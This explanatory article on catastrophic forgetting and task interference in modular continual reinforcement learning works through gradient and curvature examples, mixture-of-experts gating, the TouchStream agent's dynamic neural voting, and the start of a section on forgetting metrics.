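# Catastrophic forgetting and task interference in modular continual reinforcement learning

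## Why does an agent lose old skills when it learns new tasks?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in performance on an earlier task caused by training on a later one. McCloskey and Cohen described it in neural networks in 1989, and it is still one of the main obstacles to continual reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a series of tasks by trial and error and should still be able to do the earlier ones. Modular designs are meant to prevent this loss by keeping each task's skill in a separate part of the network.

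The agent is a program that learns by observing the state of its environment, choosing an action and receiving a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) defines the agent's goal as maximising the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent doesn't know that sum in advance, so many algorithms learn a value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given state or action. A table can hold these estimates in a very small problem, but in larger ones a neural network computes them. What the agent has learned is then stored in the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how inputs become outputs. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, which is a measure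 of error.

Researchers usually define a task as an environment whose rules and rewards stay fixed. In a task sequence, the agent meets tasks one after another and can normally interact only with the current one. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with multi-task reinforcement learning, where the agent trains on a known set of tasks at the same time.

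Task interference is a broader term than forgetting. It covers any harm that one task does to the learning or performance of another through shared weights or conflicting demands, so it can affect new tasks as well as old ones, even when tasks are not learned in sequence. Forward transfer is the gain or loss in learning a new task that results from earlier learning. Plasticity is the ability to keep learning new tasks well, and it can decline over a long sequence of tasks. Plasticity conflicts with retention because changing weights to learn a new task can also erase what they stored for an old one. Researchers call this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma.

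A modular agent divides its network to try to avoid the dilemma. A task module is a part of the network, or a stored set of weights or masks, reserved for one task or skill. Designers usually freeze a module once the agent has learned its task, so that later training doesn't change the module's weights. A switching controller, also called a meta-controller, gate or router, selects the module that acts, or blends the outputs of several modules.

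### How training on one task damages another

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights; the multiple is the step size, η. Write g for the gradient of the old task's loss and h for the gradient of the new task's loss, both at the current weights. After one step of training on the new task, the old task's loss changes by approximately

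ΔL ≈ −η (g · h)

where the dot product g · h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the dot product is negative and the old loss rises. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, call that case interference and the opposite case, where training on one task helps the other, synergy. The idea is older: *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) already proposed an extra training objective that rewards large dot products, so that a network would share weights where gradients agree and keep them apart where they clash.

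There is something odd about this formula. Once the agent has mastered the old task, the old loss is close to a minimum, its gradient g is close to zero, and the predicted change is close to zero too. On this account a well-learned skill should be safe, and it plainly isn't. The missing harm is in the next term of the expansion:

ΔL ≈ ½ × (curvature along d) × (length of d)²

Here d is the total change in the weights, and the curvature measures how sharply the old loss bends upward in that direction. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) proves that, starting from a local minimum of the old loss, all the forgetting comes from this term and higher-order ones. For small changes, forgetting therefore depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the old loss curves along the way. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic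 Forgetting* (2026) breaks the effect down the same way. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) concludes that a network in a wide, shallow minimum forgets less for the same displacement than one in a narrow minimum. *PLATE* (2026) turns the same reasoning into a design rule, confining new learning to directions in which the old loss is nearly flat. However, measuring the old loss's curvature reliably tends to require old data, which the agent may no longer have.

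A network with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Let the output be w1x1 + w2x2, let both weights equal 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The old task has input (1, 1) and target 2. The network outputs 2, so the loss is zero. The new task has input (1, 0) and target −1. The network outputs 1, which is too high by 2.

The new gradient is (2, 0) and the old gradient is (0, 0), so their dot product is zero and the first formula predicts no harm. A step with η = 0.1 lowers the first weight to 0.8 and the old output to 1.8. The old loss rises from zero to 0.02, entirely because of curvature. The old task is now off its minimum, with a gradient of (−0.2, −0.2). The new task's gradient is (1.8, 0), so the dot product is −0.36. In the second step, the first formula therefore contributes a rise of 0.036, and curvature adds about 0.016. The two accounts describe the same process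 at different moments, since curvature causes the initial damage and the gradients conflict from then on.

Training on the new task stops when w1 reaches −1. The second weight, w2, doesn't change because x2 is zero in the new task, so w2 has no effect on the output. The final weights are (−1, 1), and the output on the old task has fallen from 2 to 0. The weights moved by (−2, 0), a squared length of 4, and the curvature along that move is 1. The curvature formula multiplies these and takes half, giving a loss of 2, which is exact in this case. In a deep network the formula is only approximate, and it becomes less accurate the further the weights move.

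This damage was avoidable, because the weights (−1, 3) solve both tasks, giving 2 on the old input and −1 on the new one. The weights could have reached this solution from their starting point by lowering w1 and raising w2 by the same amount, which leaves the old output unchanged throughout. But sequential fine-tuning trains one network on each task in turn with no protection for earlier ones, so nothing kept the weights on that path.

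Orthogonal gradient descent, a method that Singh and colleagues build on, does follow the flat path. It stores gradient directions from old tasks, here multiples of (1, 1), and removes any component along them from every new update, so training ends at (−1, 3). The method guarantees protection only against first-order harm to old tasks and only for the stored directions, and it can reduce plasticity. When Singh and colleagues ran it on images of handwritten digits split into five tasks, the network finished with 99.9% accuracy on the first task and only 42.7% on the last.

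Three other remedies that need no modules appear throughout this literature, mostly as baselines for modular agents. Replay mixes stored or generated experience from earlier tasks into training on the new one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to its importance to earlier tasks. Joint training trains on all tasks together instead of in sequence.

In the two-weight network, joint training and replay of the old input both reach (−1, 3). EWC does worse. It gives both weights equal importance, and with a penalty strength of 1 it stops at (0, 1), where the network's output is off by 1 on each task. Because EWC scores each weight separately, it cannot represent that a change in w1 is harmless if a change in w2 offsets it.

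### When two tasks demand opposite things

If both tasks in the example instead have the input (1, 0), with target 1 in the first and −1 in the second, the weight w1 would have to be 1 and −1 at once. A larger network doesn't help, because any fixed function gives one output for each input. Joint training and replay both settle on an output of 0, which is wrong for both tasks. A task signal removes the conflict. With a third input that is +1 during the first task and −1 during the second, a network can solve both by outputting that input.

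Conflicts like this are easy to produce in reinforcement learning, because two tasks can share every state and differ only in what they reward. Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a small four-room world in *Same State, Different Task*. The agent always starts from the same square, but the goal is in the room below in one task and in the room to the left in the other, so "go down" has a high value in the first task and a low value in the second. Kessler and colleagues use "interference" only for this kind of incompatibility and treat forgetting as a separate problem, which is a narrower usage than the one adopted above. They also explain that a shared replay buffer fails here because it ends up holding different rewards for the same state and action, which leaves the value estimate with no consistent target to converge on.

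In their simplest demonstration, Kessler and colleagues use images that each contain two handwritten digits. The first task is to name the digit at the top left, and the second is to name the one at the bottom right. Networks with a single output layer forgot the first task almost completely, even with EWC or a gradient-constraint method to protect it. Giving the network a separate output layer for each task removed the problem. Their agent, OWL, applies the same idea to policies.

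Much earlier work did not reveal the difficulty because its tasks were different games or different simulated robots, so the agent could identify the task from the observation alone. An agent that does well on a sequence of unrelated games may still fail on two tasks in the same kitchen.

The two-weight network suggests that forgetting need not increase steadily as tasks become more different. Repeating the old task does no harm. Neither does a new task with input (1, −1), which is at right angles to the old input. With target −1, training ends at weights (0.5, 1.5) and the old output stays at 2. The damage came from a new input that overlapped with the old one but had a different target. Two studies of neural networks, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) and *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021), found the most forgetting when tasks were of intermediate similarity.

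In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) looked for such a relation in reinforcement learning. The tasks were maze-like graphs that an agent had to cross from the westernmost point to the easternmost in as few steps as possible. Graham trained each agent for 2,500 episodes on a base graph and 2,500 on a distorted version of it, then tested it on the base graph again. Graham ran a hundred trials at each of three graph sizes. The agents used tabular Q-learning without a neural network, so forgetting comes from the new task overwriting table entries that the old one needs, not from weights shared across states.

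Forgetting varied enormously, and some agents' routes changed in length by thousands of steps, but task similarity by itself had no statistically significant effect. In the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar pairs of graphs, lower for pairs in between, and higher again for very different ones. In the largest size it was roughly flat. The pattern in the smaller sizes is nearly the reverse of the neural-network result, but the thesis does little to settle how similarity affects forgetting. Graham measured forgetting as the absolute change in path length, so an agent that improved on the old graph also counted as forgetting. The test policy also chose its actions partly at random, which adds noise that the absolute value turns into apparent forgetting. In addition, few pairs of graphs were extremely similar or extremely different.

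### What reinforcement learning adds

Everything so far except the tabular experiment would apply equally to a network that classifies photographs. Standard supervised learning assumes that examples arrive independently from a fixed distribution. In reinforcement learning, as Khetarpal and colleagues point out, the data are correlated in time and come from no fixed distribution, partly because the policy determines which data the agent sees. An agent that starts turning left at a junction stops collecting experience of the right-hand path, so an error about that path can go uncorrected for a long time. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a taxi-driving agent that meets a morning rush, a midday lull and an evening rush. If it updates greedily on current traffic, it forgets more about mornings with every hour of evening traffic.

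Value estimates make forgetting worse. An agent normally trains its estimate for one state toward the reward it received plus its own estimate for the next state. The target is partly the network's own output, so it shifts whenever the weights change. An error in one state's estimate then spreads to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

Many algorithms also keep a replay buffer of past experience and train on random samples from it. This gives some protection against forgetting, but only while the old experience is still in the buffer. The buffer is usually a fixed-length queue, so new experience pushes out the oldest.

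A November 2026 experiment shows that last effect unusually clearly. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues trained simulated cars on four parking tasks, switching tasks every 500,000 steps: perpendicular spaces, spaces at 25° and at 50°, and parallel parking. They compared three algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) discards its data after each round of updates, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) had a buffer of one million steps, and Drama learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO policy inside that model.

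PPO and Drama became much worse at perpendicular parking right after the first task switch, although the next task differed only in the angle of the space. SAC kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, and its replay buffer offers a convincing explanation. Until step one million, the buffer still held every perpendicular attempt, so SAC was in effect training on old and new tasks together. By step 1.25 million, the buffer had discarded about half of those attempts. SAC therefore delayed the forgetting but did not prevent it. Nolle and colleagues did not repeat the sequence with other buffer sizes, so the timing is the only evidence that the buffer was responsible. Drama's learned model did not visibly reduce forgetting, possibly because the policy trained inside it was as specific to each task as any other PPO policy.

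The networks had enough capacity for all four skills. When the researchers drew a task at random for each episode, over two million steps in total, all three algorithms reached about the same success rates as agents trained on one task alone. This joint training requires knowing the tasks in advance, which isn't possible when they arrive in sequence.

They also tried EWC on PPO. With a single previous task, the penalised loss is

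L = (loss on the new task) + Σ (λ/2) F (w − w*)²

where the sum runs over the weights, w* is a weight's value after the old task, F is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without EWC, success rates on earlier tasks fell by 0.904 on average between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect record. The best setting cut the fall to 0.764. Raising λ to 10 did not improve retention over λ = 1 and roughly halved the small benefit that earlier training had for later tasks. The runs that Nolle and colleagues report are few, five each for PPO and SAC and three for Drama, but an improvement that leaves most of the loss in place is not much of a remedy.

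An agent can score poorly late in a sequence without having lost a skill, because a task was badly specified or the sequence started badly. In the same study, all three algorithms struggled with parallel parking even when they trained on nothing else. The reward, designed for perpendicular spaces, penalised a car that had parked neatly but faced the other way. PPO mastered the task only after the researchers changed the reward and retuned the training settings. When the agents trained in the reverse order, starting with parallel parking, they also did worse on the tasks that followed.

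### Interference without a change of task

Two older studies found the same kind of harm without a sequence of tasks. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, tested whether it could occur within a single video game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent stopped improving at a score of about 6,600. They then trained a copy of the agent, with separate weights, starting every episode where the original had got stuck. The copy reached 14,500. The original could not learn the later part of the game without getting worse at the earlier part. A failure to explore does not explain why it got stuck, because its buffer already contained experience from beyond that point.

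Across the suite of Atari games, the copy improved on the original by a median of 25%. Doubling the training time of a single agent gained 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network gained no more than 7.4%. Some of the copy's advantage may come from spending all its practice time on the difficult stretch. A second measurement avoids this problem. Fedus and colleagues divided games into segments by score, trained on one segment, and measured the error of the value estimate in the others while holding the learning targets fixed. In *Pong*, training on one segment generally reduced the error everywhere, but in *Montezuma's Revenge*, training on any of the first five segments raised the error in all the others. *Breakout* also showed interference, even though it has no rooms or story.

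Replay did not prevent forgetting. As the agent progressed, the mix of experience it trained on shifted from the first stage to all stages, then to the last stage alone, and then swung back and forth. A game designed as one task may therefore behave like several, and nothing in the game marks the boundaries between them.

Schiewer and Wiskott (2021), in *Modular Networks Prevent Catastrophic Interference in Model-Based Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, studied a different component, the dynamics model, which is a network that predicts the next observation and reward from the current observation and an action. A planner runs the model forward for many steps and picks the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome. The tasks were three small mazes, seen through a five-by-five-cell window, so views from different mazes often looked alike. One agent had a single large dynamics model,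 while the other had a separate model for each maze and a classifier that chose among them, an early example of task modules with a switching controller. Both had the same number of weights, and both received the task's identity as a training signal.

The two agents did about equally well in the first maze, but the agent with separate models did clearly better in the second and third. Schiewer and Wiskott then decoded the predictions back into pictures. The single model's predictions regularly switched from one maze to another partway through, so the planner used predictions that included nonexistent rewards or left out real ones. The separate models made this error much less often. The same pattern appeared in two tasks in a 3D shooting game, though that comparison is based on a single training run.

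These tasks were trained together, not in sequence, so the single model suffered from interference rather than forgetting in the strict sense. In the parking study, by contrast, joint training worked well. One difference is that the parking agents had to learn a policy, whereas this network had to predict what would happen next. The research group at Ruhr University Bochum conjectures in a summary that a dynamics model has to get right the details that differ between tasks, while a policy can benefit from what the tasks have in common. Another likely factor is that a parking agent can see the angle of its goal. In the mazes, a single view was often not enough to identify the task, so the classifier needed a memory of earlier views and actions.

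## How does an agent with task modules and a switching controller work?

The maze agent that kept a separate model for each maze, with a classifier to choose among them, follows a design from the early 1990s. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that sets how much each expert counts for a given input. They wanted to reduce interference, which they argued makes a single network learn slowly and generalise poorly when it is trained on different subtasks at different times. If the gate passes an input to only one or a few experts, an error changes only the weights of those experts and the gate, so the other experts keep what they have learned.

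The gate computes a score x for each expert and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

p_j = exp(x_j) / Σ exp(x_i)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1, and a higher score earns a larger share.

The natural approach to training such a system is to blend the experts' outputs in these proportions and compare the blend with the target. Hinton explains in *Lecture 15* of a course on neural networks that each expert trained this way is always compensating for the combined error of the others. Suppose the target is 10 and two equally weighted experts, A and B, output 12 and 4. The blend is 8, which is too low, so gradient descent raises both outputs, and A moves further from the target to make up for B.

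Jacobs and colleagues instead scored each expert separately, as if the gate picked one at random with probability p:

E = Σ p_i (d − o_i)²

Here d is the target and o_i is the output of expert i. A now comes down toward 10 and B rises toward it. The gate learns from the same error. The squared errors are 4 and 36, with a weighted average of 20, and gradient descent raises the weight of any expert that does better than the average, so A will get more weight on similar inputs. The remaining flaw is that B gets a larger correction than A, although A fits better. In their experiments the researchers therefore used a different error, −log Σ p_i exp(−(d − o_i)²/2), which gives most of the correction to the expert that already fits best. In this example A gets practically all of the correction, and B can specialise in something else.

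They tried the method on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts and ordinary networks with about as many weights all classified 90% of the test cases correctly. But the mixtures needed about 1,100 passes through the training data, while the ordinary networks needed 2,200 or more. In every run, all but two or three experts ended up with mixing weights of effectively zero.

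Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, increased the number of vowels to ten and found that the mixture was also more accurate than a single network. When the networks received only the two main resonant frequencies of each vowel, the mixture misclassified 15.1% of vowels from new speakers, compared with 23.3% for the single network. How the experts divided the work depended heavily on the gate's input. A gate that received only the frequencies tended to group vowels by tongue position, while one that also received the speaker's identity grouped speakers roughly into men, women and children.

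The experts all trained at the same time on the whole data set, so this was not continual learning. The gate also remained trainable throughout, which is harmless while examples of every subtask keep arriving but becomes a problem when tasks come one after another.

### Choosing one module or blending several

With hard selection, the controller runs only one module. With soft weighting, it takes a weighted sum of the outputs of several modules. A common compromise is Top-K gating, which keeps the K modules with the highest scores and applies the softmax to those alone. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes soft weighting as smooth averaging, whereas under Top-K the set of active experts changes abruptly from one region of inputs to the next.

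Soft weighting is easier to train because a small change in a score changes the output slightly, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. Under hard selection, a small change in a score usually has no effect unless it changes which module is selected.

Blending can also go wrong in reinforcement learning, because combining modules that each favor a sensible action can produce a bad one. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle. One module assigns probabilities of 0.5 to steering left, 0.4 to going straight and 0.1 to steering right. Another assigns 0 to left, 0.4 to straight and 0.6 to right. If the modules have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the blend gives 0.30 to left, 0.40 to straight and 0.30 to right. An agent that takes the most probable action drives into the obstacle, although neither module ranked that action first. Hard selection would follow the first module and steer left. *Robust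 Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes both options for an agent with several expert policies. The gate computes its weights once, at the start of an episode. The hard version then follows one policy to the end, while the soft version mixes all the policies' action probabilities at every step.

In practice, blending experts can end up close to hard routing, which picks just one. Nowlan and Hinton reported that their trained gate nearly always gave one expert a weight near 1. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) tested language models with frozen experts, each a small set of add-on weights, and similarly found that the router leaned toward one expert when it blended two. Hard routing scored 72.07 and 79.80 in two comparisons, against 70.81 and 78.33 for the blend. The lead is narrow, but hard routing is also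 simpler and applies each expert at the strength it had in training.

### The TouchStream agent

Feigelis, Sheffer and Yamins (2017), in *Modular Continual Learning in a Unified Visual Environment*, built a reinforcement learning agent that applies soft weighting layer by layer inside its modules. It is a useful example because it has all the usual components: a frozen backbone, small task modules and a learned switching controller.

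The agent operates a simulated touchscreen called TouchStream. At each step it receives a 224-by-224-pixel image and a reward, then touches one pixel, so it has 50,176 possible actions. It gets no information about where the buttons are or whether the screen has any. In a stimulus-response task, it might earn a reward for touching the right half of the screen after a picture of a dog and the left half after a butterfly. In a match-to-sample task, it sees a sample image and then has to touch the matching picture on the next screen. In a localization task, it has to touch two opposite corners of a box around an object.

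Because every task uses the same screen and the same kind of action, nobody has to design a new output layer for each one, but the agent has to discover each task's interface by trial and error. The shared screen also allows the direct conflicts described in the previous section, since one task can reward touching the left side for a dog while another rewards touching the right.

The backbone is VGG-16, an image-recognition network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. For each image it produces 4,096 numbers, or features, which the task modules take as input instead of the raw pixels. Its weights stay fixed throughout, so learning a new task can't damage or improve the agent's vision.

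### Predicting a reward for every touch

A module is a small network that predicts the reward that will follow a candidate touch. Its inputs are the candidate touch, the previous touch, and the features of the current and previous images. Repeating the prediction for many candidate touches gives a reward map, a heat map of predicted reward across the screen. The module produces two maps, one for the reward right after the touch and one for the reward a step later. Feigelis and colleagues call the method reward map prediction, or ReMaP.

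Evaluating all 50,176 touches at every step would be slow, so the agent evaluates a random sample. *A Useful Motif for Flexible Task Learning* (Feigelis and Yamins, 2017), an earlier version of the work, used 1,000 candidates for most tasks and 5,000 for localization. The agent turns each map into probabilities by subtracting the lowest prediction from every prediction in that map, then dividing by the total. Predictions of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and then about 0.89, 0.11 and 0. The agent draws its touch from whichever map has the larger variance, on the reasoning that some moments matter more for the reward than others. It then compares the prediction for the chosen touch with the reward it received and adjusts the module by gradient descent.

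This problem is easier than most in reinforcement learning because the training target is a real reward at most two steps away, so the problem of shifting targets does not arise. Results from TouchStream therefore provide little evidence about modules that must learn long-term value estimates.

### Three features of an efficient module

Feigelis and colleagues wanted modules that were small and quick to learn. They began by writing down a perfect solution to the dog-and-butterfly task:

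predicted reward = H( ReLU(s) × ReLU(a) + ReLU(−s) × ReLU(−a) )

The number s is a weighted sum of the image features, positive for a dog and negative for a butterfly. The number a is the horizontal position of the touch, positive to the right of center. ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, while H outputs 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. If a dog gives s = 3 and the agent touches at a = 50, the first product is 150, the second is 0, and the predicted reward is 1. If it touches at a = −50, both products and the predicted reward are 0.

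The researchers built three general features of this formula into their EMS (early bottleneck, multiplicative and symmetric) module.

- **Early bottleneck.** The module squeezes the 4,096 image features down to a few numbers before combining them with the touch. The formula needs only one number. The EMS modules used layers of 8 units for stimulus-response tasks and 32 for match-to-sample tasks.
- **Multiplicative interaction.** The correct touch depends on the image, and a product expresses that directly. The module gets its products by squaring: (u + v)² contains the term 2uv, so a layer that squares a sum of image and touch signals makes their product available to the next layer.
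- **Symmetry.** The formula has one term for positive values and a mirror image for negative ones. The module likewise computes ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and the squares of both.

An ordinary network could learn all of this from scratch, given enough units and practice. To find out how much the built-in features help, the researchers compared 24 architectures on 12 task variants, with five random starts each and a learning rate tuned for every combination. They measured the area under each learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final performance. They then divided it by the best area any architecture reached on that task and averaged the results over the tasks.

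| Module | Score |
|---|---|
| EMS, with all three features | 0.997 |
| Without symmetry | 0.944 |
| Without multiplication | 0.818 |
| Plain network, much larger | 0.717 |
| Without symmetry or multiplication | 0.566 |
| Plain network of equal size | 0.403 |

Removing multiplication hurts performance more than removing symmetry, but removing both hurts much more than the two separate losses added together. The early bottleneck seems to help too, since a module with only that feature still beat the plain network of equal size. The large plain network shows how much size alone can help. For the stimulus-response task, Feigelis and Yamins report about 66,000 adjustable weights in a module with all three features and about 4.5 million in the largest plain network.

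Features taken from a solution to one touchscreen task unsurprisingly suit other touchscreen tasks. Feigelis and Yamins acknowledge that the advantage probably comes from the environment's spatial layout, and that this limits how far the result generalizes.

The modules also learned in a consistent order. In match-to-sample tasks, the reward maps first showed button-shaped regions where a touch might be rewarded, and only later reflected the rule for which button to press. This is a reason to expect transfer, because a new task with the same buttons but a different rule would require learning only the new rule.

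Feigelis and Yamins had already tested this idea by hand, without a controller. They trained a module on two categories, then reversed the correct sides or swapped in new categories, and froze everything except the bottleneck. The module learned faster than one starting from scratch. However, retraining the bottleneck overwrites how it separated the earlier categories, so the module loses the old task as it learns the new one.

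### Dynamic neural voting

The controller in the later paper avoids that sacrifice. When the task changes, the agent receives a cue, freezes the old module, and adds a new, untrained one. It then trains only the new module and the controller. A later section covers how an agent might notice a change without a cue.

The controller does not simply hand the screen to one module. It mixes the modules at every layer, through a process that the researchers call dynamic neural voting. Layer i works as follows:

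1. Layer i of every module receives the same input, hᵢ₋₁, which is the mixed output of the previous layer. For the first layer, the input comes from the backbone.
2. The controller joins all the resulting activations into one long list, multiplies the list by its own weight matrix Wᵢ and adds a bias bᵢ. This gives one score per module.
3. A softmax turns the scores into voting weights pᵢₘ, one for each module m.
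4. The controller adds up the modules' activations in those proportions, and the sum becomes the input to the next layer.

In symbols, with Mᵢₘ for layer i of module m:

pᵢ = softmax( Wᵢ [Mᵢ₁(hᵢ₋₁), Mᵢ₂(hᵢ₋₁), …] + bᵢ )

hᵢ = Σₘ pᵢₘ Mᵢₘ(hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose an old module and a new one have scores of 2 and 0 at some layer. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the old module's share of the mixture is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88, and the new one's is about 0.12. If the old module's activations are (1, 0) and the new module's are (0, 2), the mixture is (0.88, 0.24), and both modules receive that as the input to their next layer. The old module's next layer was trained on inputs like (1, 0), so it now receives a slightly different input, even though none of its weights have changed.

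Unit voting is a finer version that gives each position in a layer its own softmax across the modules, so the agent can take one unit mostly from the old module and its neighbor mostly from the new one. With two modules and 8 units per layer, layer voting produces 2 weights per layer and unit voting produces 16. The controller's matrices don't need to be larger, because each vote depends only on the matching unit in each module instead of the whole layer.

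All these steps are differentiable, so the controller can learn while the agent is acting, by gradient descent on the same reward-prediction errors as the new module. PathNet, by comparison, selects its pathways with a slower evolutionary search, and progressive networks connect modules through extra layers that add many more weights.

The controller's starting values mattered. The bias for the new module always started at 0.1. For the later layers, the researchers tried starting biases of up to 1.0 for the old module. With two modules, a bias of 1.0 would by itself give the old module about 71% of the vote, so the controller would favor reuse until training changed that.

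The researchers also added two small networks to help with simple interface changes. One remaps touch coordinates, for example after the screen rotates, and the other adjusts the old module's reward map. At first, both leave their input almost unchanged. When the researchers removed them, most of the benefit remained, so it came mainly from the voting.

### Switching between tasks

In the simplest experiment, the agent received the cue and added a new module, but the task stayed the same. Its performance returned almost immediately to the earlier level, and the controller gave most of its weight to the old module. Feigelis and colleagues suggest that an agent could therefore do without a reliable cue by adding a module whenever its reward dropped for a sustained period, and recycling the module if it proved unnecessary. They left this for future work.

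They then ran 15 real switches, each with three random starts. Some added new image categories or replaced the old ones. Others added buttons, rotated the screen, made the images more variable, or moved between stimulus-response and match-to-sample. They used two measures to compare an agent that had learned an earlier task with a module trained on the new task from scratch.

Relative gain compares the areas under the two learning curves:

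RGain = (AUC with switching − AUC from scratch) / AUC from scratch

If the areas are 75 and 60, the relative gain is 0.25. Transfer gain measures how soon the benefit arrives. It takes the largest gap in reward between the two agents and divides it by the time at which that gap occurs:

TGain = Δmax / T(Δmax)

A gap of 0.4 after 500 steps gives 0.0008, and the same gap after 2,000 steps gives a quarter of that.

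The agent with the voting controller learned faster than the one starting from scratch in all 15 switches, and voting by unit did somewhat better than voting by layer. Large plain modules also benefited, but EMS modules had a significantly higher transfer gain. The researchers attribute this to the EMS modules' smaller size, which gives the controller fewer units to sort through.

Relative gain divides by the performance of the agent trained from scratch, so the same improvement looks bigger when that agent learns slowly. This makes it a poor way to compare EMS modules with plain ones. Transfer gain depends on only one point in the learning curve. More importantly, both measure only how well the agent learns the new task, so neither would change if it had completely forgotten the old one.

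### Do frozen modules keep old skills?

Feigelis and colleagues write that the use of modules "obviates this problem", meaning catastrophic forgetting, but they did not test this claim. Each experiment ended after the second task. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports returning the agent to an old task after it had learned a different one, and neither gives a forgetting score. The "switch" to the original task mentioned in the supplement was another false alarm, used to check that the two interface networks did no damage at the start.

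The claim rests on the design, which supports it for the first task. The first module learned that task on its own, so if the agent turns off the controller and the interface networks and gives that module all the weight, every calculation is the same as before.

The second task is different because the agent's skill there relied on a mixture of two modules, in proportions set by the controller. In the example above, scores of 2 and 0 produced the mixture (0.88, 0.24). If training on a third task shifts the controller so that the same activations now get scores of 0 and 2, the mixture becomes (0.12, 1.76). The next layer then receives a very different input, and the agent may lose the second skill even though both modules are intact.

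Adding a third module changes the mixture before any training takes place. If the new module also gets a score of 0, the weights become 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The controller's matrix also has to grow to include inputs and a score for the new module.

Frozen modules therefore preserve an old skill only if the agent also keeps or can recover the wiring that combined them. In TouchStream, this wiring includes the controller's matrices and biases, any interface networks, and a record of which modules were used. Saving a typical set of voting weights would not be enough, because the controller computes new ones for every input. Feigelis and colleagues do not describe saving a copy of the controller for each task.

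A theoretical result from He et al. shows how much of a skill the gate can hold. They consider experts that each output a constant, whatever the input. Averaging these experts in fixed proportions gives another constant, but a softmax gate whose weights depend on the input can combine enough of them to approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. In such a system, the gate holds everything the agent has learned about its inputs, so freezing the experts would protect almost nothing.

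An agent that has lost its wiring might relearn it. The false-alarm test is encouraging because the controller found the right module very quickly, but it had only two modules to choose from, and the task was the one it had just been doing. Relearning also requires new experience, so the agent would perform badly for a while each time an old task returned. Router drift, in which later training changes which modules the controller selects for an old task, has its own section below.

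Other designs build the connections to earlier modules into each new module. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces *CompoNet*, an architecture in which each module has its own attention heads. These small components weight the outputs of earlier policies according to the current state, and the module then adds its own contribution. Freezing a module also freezes its attention heads, so later tasks cannot change how it uses earlier policies.

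Another option is to save the finished mixture. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed backbone and gives each task a mask that switches individual connections on or off. The mask gives each connection a score and keeps those that score zero or more. For a new task, the agent mixes the scores of relevant old masks with those of a new one. With equal weights, a connection that scores −0.2 in an old mask and 0.5 in the new one gets 0.15, so it stays on. When the task ends, the agent stores the mixed scores and freezes them. It then no longer needs the mixing weights, only a way to know which mask to load.

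Nath and colleagues measured forgetting in an agent that reused masks and found none on two suites of tasks, one of decision trees and one of grid navigation. But an agent can retain its skills and still perform poorly. Agents that learned every task from scratch also had no forgetting, yet their average performance over training was only 0.22 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.94 and 0.73 for the agent that reused masks.

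Feigelis and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet shown their approach could handle dozens or hundreds of switches in a row. The agent could not decide for itself when to build a new module, and it could not merge several modules when one smaller module would do. Its tasks needed only one step of memory and two steps of foresight, and the researchers expected that navigation or strategic games would require a recurrent memory. They hoped later versions would learn to operate smartphones and websites, and eventually robots.

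## How are forgetting and transfer measured?

The usual protocol in continual reinforcement learning tests old skills after new training, which the TouchStream experiments did not do. Researchers fix the order of the tasks, train the agent for the same number of steps on each, and regularly pause training to test it on every task in the sequence, including those it has not reached yet. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of tasks built on the video game *Doom*, allows 200,000 steps per task and tests the agent on every task after each 1,000 steps. Each test lasts ten episodes per task, where an episode is one attempt from start to finish.

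Averaging scores across tasks requires a common scale. Many suites use the success rate, which already runs from 0 to 1. COOM's tasks use different measures, such as kills or time survived, so Tomilin and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 is the performance of an agent that acts at random and 1 is that of an agent trained on that task alone until it stops improving.

### Three measures and a worked example

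Suppose an agent learns three tasks in order and gets these invented scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score after training on task 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Test score after training on task 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Test score after training on task 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average score while training on this task | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
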